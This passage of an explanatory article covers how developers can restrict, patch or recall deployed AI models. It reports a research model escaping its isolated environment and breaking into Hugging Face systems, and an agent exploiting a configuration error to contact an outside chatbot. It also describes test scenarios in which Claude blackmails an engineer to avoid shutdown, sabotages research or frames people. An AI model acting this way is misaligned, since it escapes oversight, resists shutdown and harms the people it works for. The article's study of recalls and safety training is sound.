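| Limits on frequency | Caps prompts, tool calls, users or applications | Usage records that show what is normal | Work slows down, and heavy users hit the cap |
| Limits on functions | Filters outputs, shortens the text the model can take in, or turns off fine-tuning | Filters, and tests for the dangerous ability | Filters block some legitimate requests, and long prompts fail |
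| Limits on uses | Bans high-stakes uses, or cuts off tools such as web browsing | Knowledge of what customers do with the model | Affected applications need another model |
| Shutdown | Withdraws the model, powers off the machines or deletes it | Fallbacks, and someone with authority to decide | Applications without a fallback stop working |

A developer can combine these measures. If somebody used a model to design a dangerous pathogen, for example, the developer could keep safety-critical customers on that model and move everyone else to the previous one until the problem is fixed.

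A much smaller measure than withdrawing the whole model would suit a fault like the race adjustment in GPT-4's kidney estimates. The provider could redirect requests for these estimates to a calculator and leave the rest of the model unchanged. Withdrawal would interrupt thousands of applications that have nothing to do with kidneys.

Partial measures can also leave a gap. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a company considers cutting off everyone except its approved customers but decides against it because attackers could continue by breaking into those customers' accounts.

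### Preparing for a recall

Someone must have the authority to act at any hour. In another scenario, a model starts hijacking other users' requests at one in the morning. By five, the security team knows something is badly wrong, but the chief executive is asleep. The team leader consults a written plan and shuts the model down without further approval.

The alarm in this scenario is less reassuring. It automatically cuts off most customers once they mark 3% of responses as unsatisfactory. At first about 15% of responses are wrong, but people see only a tenth of those because software uses the rest without showing them to anyone. If the 3% is a share of all responses, customers could mark at most 1.5%, and the alarm would not go off until about 30% of responses were wrong. A provider whose model runs mostly inside other companies' software would therefore need to test outputs itself.

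If an alarm goes off too easily, staff interrupt customers for nothing or learn to ignore it. O'Brien and colleagues recommend a low threshold for mild responses, such as filtering, and a high one for shutdown.

Developers also need to prepare their contracts for a recall. A developer that guarantees minimum uptime could feel pressure to restore a dangerous model, so the paper recommends an exception for emergencies. It also recommends requiring critical customers to keep a fallback, which could be an older model, ordinary software or human staff. Contracts should require partners that hold their own copy of the weights to follow the developer's decision. Otherwise, a recall would cover only the developer's own platform, as Anthropic's routine retirements do when AWS keeps offering the same model.

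When the developer acts, it should contact safety-critical customers first, and it can reach individual subscribers by email or public announcement. But it may know only that a software company uses its model, not that the company's product runs in an emergency department.

A shutdown harms customers most, and in some industries it could cause deaths. The developer also risks losing business to competitors that take less care. These harms grow as more people build on a model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many customers could depend on either. A company would find it much harder to withdraw a model that quickly if hospitals had used it for a year.

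### Measures that developers have adopted

OpenAI now uses several of these measures on released models, as it described in *Managing frontier AI risk* on November 18, 2026. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, covers the document in detail. Automated classifiers block dangerous user requests and model actions. AI agents and staff also investigate users after the fact, looking for cyberattacks, work on biological weapons and attempts to copy the model. They can combine evidence from several accounts, which a filter looking at one request can't do.

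OpenAI also restricts some of its models' strongest abilities to people it has vetted, through programmes called Daybreak for cyber defence and Rosalind for life sciences. O'Brien and colleagues proposed approved lists like these, but OpenAI uses them as a permanent condition of access, not just in an emergency.

OpenAI's preparations for an emergency are harder to judge. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* describes an incident response plan under which staff assess a problem's severity, contain it, look for the root cause and decide whether to notify the authorities. Reports can come from customers, regulators or the press as well as from automated monitoring. The description includes neither product recalls nor fallbacks for customers. The plan may include both, but a hospital couldn't count on that when deciding what to keep in reserve.

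OpenAI has gone further in publicly disclosing faults. In September 2026 it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Any employee can propose an incident for disclosure, and its Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. Public reports help researchers, but owners of medical products also need to know whether their product uses the affected model.

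OpenAI and Anthropic also routinely withdraw whole models, but they give notice and have a successor ready. OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o update was closer to an emergency recall, and the company could simply return users to the previous version.

Anthropic has studied a faster way to limit a model's functions. A 2026 post on its *Alignment Science Blog* describes isolating dangerous knowledge in separate parts of a model, which the developer can switch on or off. A company that trained a model this way could disable one subject without retraining the rest, provided it had predicted before training which subject would cause problems.

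### Stopping research jobs

According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt a job, but this figure applies to research, not to customers' products. The company built Control Room, the system that does this, after a research model escaped its isolated environment in July 2026 and broke into systems at Hugging Face.

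Control Room acts on the computers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher forgot to write a stop function into a program. The 35-second delay arises because those computers briefly store the result of each permission check. If Control Room fails, frontier research models stop. That rule is sensible for an experiment, but in a product it would cut off every customer whenever the control system broke down.

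A fast switch helps only after someone has found the problem and decided to act, which can take much longer than 35 seconds. On September 20, an AI agent in training exploited a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI took about two and a half hours more to stop the job.

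OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. It had already paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports, and it held back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra until the model met its safety standards. These decisions delayed OpenAI's work, but no customer had to replace anything. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* likewise distinguishes the company's research settings from those in which customers use released models.

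### Patching websites and recalling robotaxis

Software companies have issued urgent corrections for decades, and their experience shows how much work remains once a fix exists. On October 21, 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws with help from OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

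The people who run each website or its server still had to install the fix. Meanwhile, attackers could study the same flaws, and news of them had leaked early. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. This was a fallback of a kind, since a website can serve fewer visitors for a few days. By October 26, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but SC Media UK had found no reports of mass attacks. The lack of reports is good news about the first five days, but it doesn't show how many sites had installed the fix.

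Security teams try to avoid such a race by telling affected companies about a flaw before telling the public. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that AI developers do the same when a fault probably affects competitors' models. They also describe the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders took over a trusted company's update process and used it to send malicious code to thousands of customers. A developer that can change every copy of a model at once has to protect that access, because an intruder who gains it can change every copy too.

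Waymo controls its whole fleet of driverless taxis. It doesn't have to search for its cars or persuade their owners to accept an update, so it avoids most of the obstacles that slowed the medical corrections. Central control speeds up the delivery of a fix, but engineers still have to develop it first. By November 30, 2026, Waymo had issued two safety recalls and still had no fix for one of them, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

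It also lets a company restrict a product without withdrawing it. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, after several entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, but its cars kept running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

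This is a limit on uses in the sense of *Deployment corrections*, and most of the service kept running. Waymo could enforce it easily because it chooses its cars' routes. A language model provider that banned medical use would have to infer from each request whether a doctor, a student or a novelist was asking.

### Whether the patch removes the fault

A corrected model can pass the test that exposed the fault and still have the fault. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found this in *Teaching Claude Why*, while trying to stop Anthropic's models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and has the chance to blackmail him. The researchers averaged the results of this test and two others, on sabotaging research and framing people for crimes.

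They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of similar cases in which the model refused to do anything wrong. Next they regenerated the examples with extra instructions about ethics, so that the model explained its reasons more fully, and removed those instructions before training. Finally they tried quite different examples, in which a person faces a dilemma and asks the model for advice. The table gives the amount of training text in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

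| Training examples | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22% |
| Similar cases | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar cases with better reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of those cases | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The last two versions look equally good on these tests alone. The researchers also ran an automated audit that covered a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on similar cases didn't reduce misbehaviour on the audit, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. The audit was an older version of the one Anthropic uses, and it can only detect the kinds of misbehaviour it tests for.

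The reasoning in the advice mattered more than the topic. When the researchers didn't have Claude rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, misbehaviour rose to 19%, almost as high as with no added training.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which AWS still offers, was released with a similar narrow fix. Anthropic trained it on cases like the tests, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations far from those cases, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the broader methods.

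During a recall, a developer could easily mislead itself by training on more of the kind of request that revealed a fault, repeating the original test and announcing that it had fixed the problem. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes misbehaviour harder to detect, because the test no longer gives a useful signal. The developer could guard against this by setting aside a different set of tests before starting the repair.

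The same researchers think training directly on a fault is sensible when the problem is narrow, such as one trick for getting round a model's safeguards. Before treating an outdated kidney equation as equally narrow, a developer would have to check that the model doesn't go back to it when a question is reworded or asks only for a patient's result.

A patch should also survive later training. In experiments on smaller models, the benefits of teaching Claude its written principles lasted through further reinforcement learning. The researchers didn't report whether a narrow patch would last as well.

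In a version of the sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Software vendors often give an assistant their own brand name, so a fix the developer confirmed under one name could be weaker in the product. Vendors should repeat the tests with the name and instructions their customers will get.

### What a recall needs for each kind of model

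A recall has to do five things, and whether the developer can do them depends on how customers got the model. In the table, a hosted model is one that customers reach directly through the developer's API.

| Requirement | Hosted model | Model inside a vendor's product | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding copies | Request records show which accounts use it | The developer can identify the vendor, and the vendor its customers | Public tags identify the base of only about a quarter of models on Hugging Face, and private copies are invisible |
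| Telling owners | The developer can contact each account | The notice passes through the vendor, and often depends on a contract | A public notice may never reach people who use a renamed copy or a fine-tune |
| Changing them | The developer can reroute requests or switch the model off | The vendor has to test a new version, and each customer may have to install it | Each owner has to replace or retrain the model |
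| Confirming the change | Records show which version answered, and separate tests show whether the fault has gone | Each customer needs a version record and tests on its own cases | Only the owner can check a private copy |
| Providing a fallback | An earlier model or another provider's, if the customer has tested it | The previous version of the product, or staff doing the work by hand | The old copy still runs, so there is no outage, but the fault continues |

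Confirming the change means checking separately which model produced an answer and whether the answer is right. A version record covers only the first check, like the result code on a kidney test.

Products in the middle column can have the drawbacks of either of the other two. If a vendor's product sends its requests to a hosted model, the developer can switch that model off instantly, and a hospital may lose a tool because of a company it has never heard of. If the vendor runs its own copy, the hospital keeps the tool but may not learn of the fault. The vendor can reduce both risks by telling customers which model the product contains and testing a backup model before it needs one.
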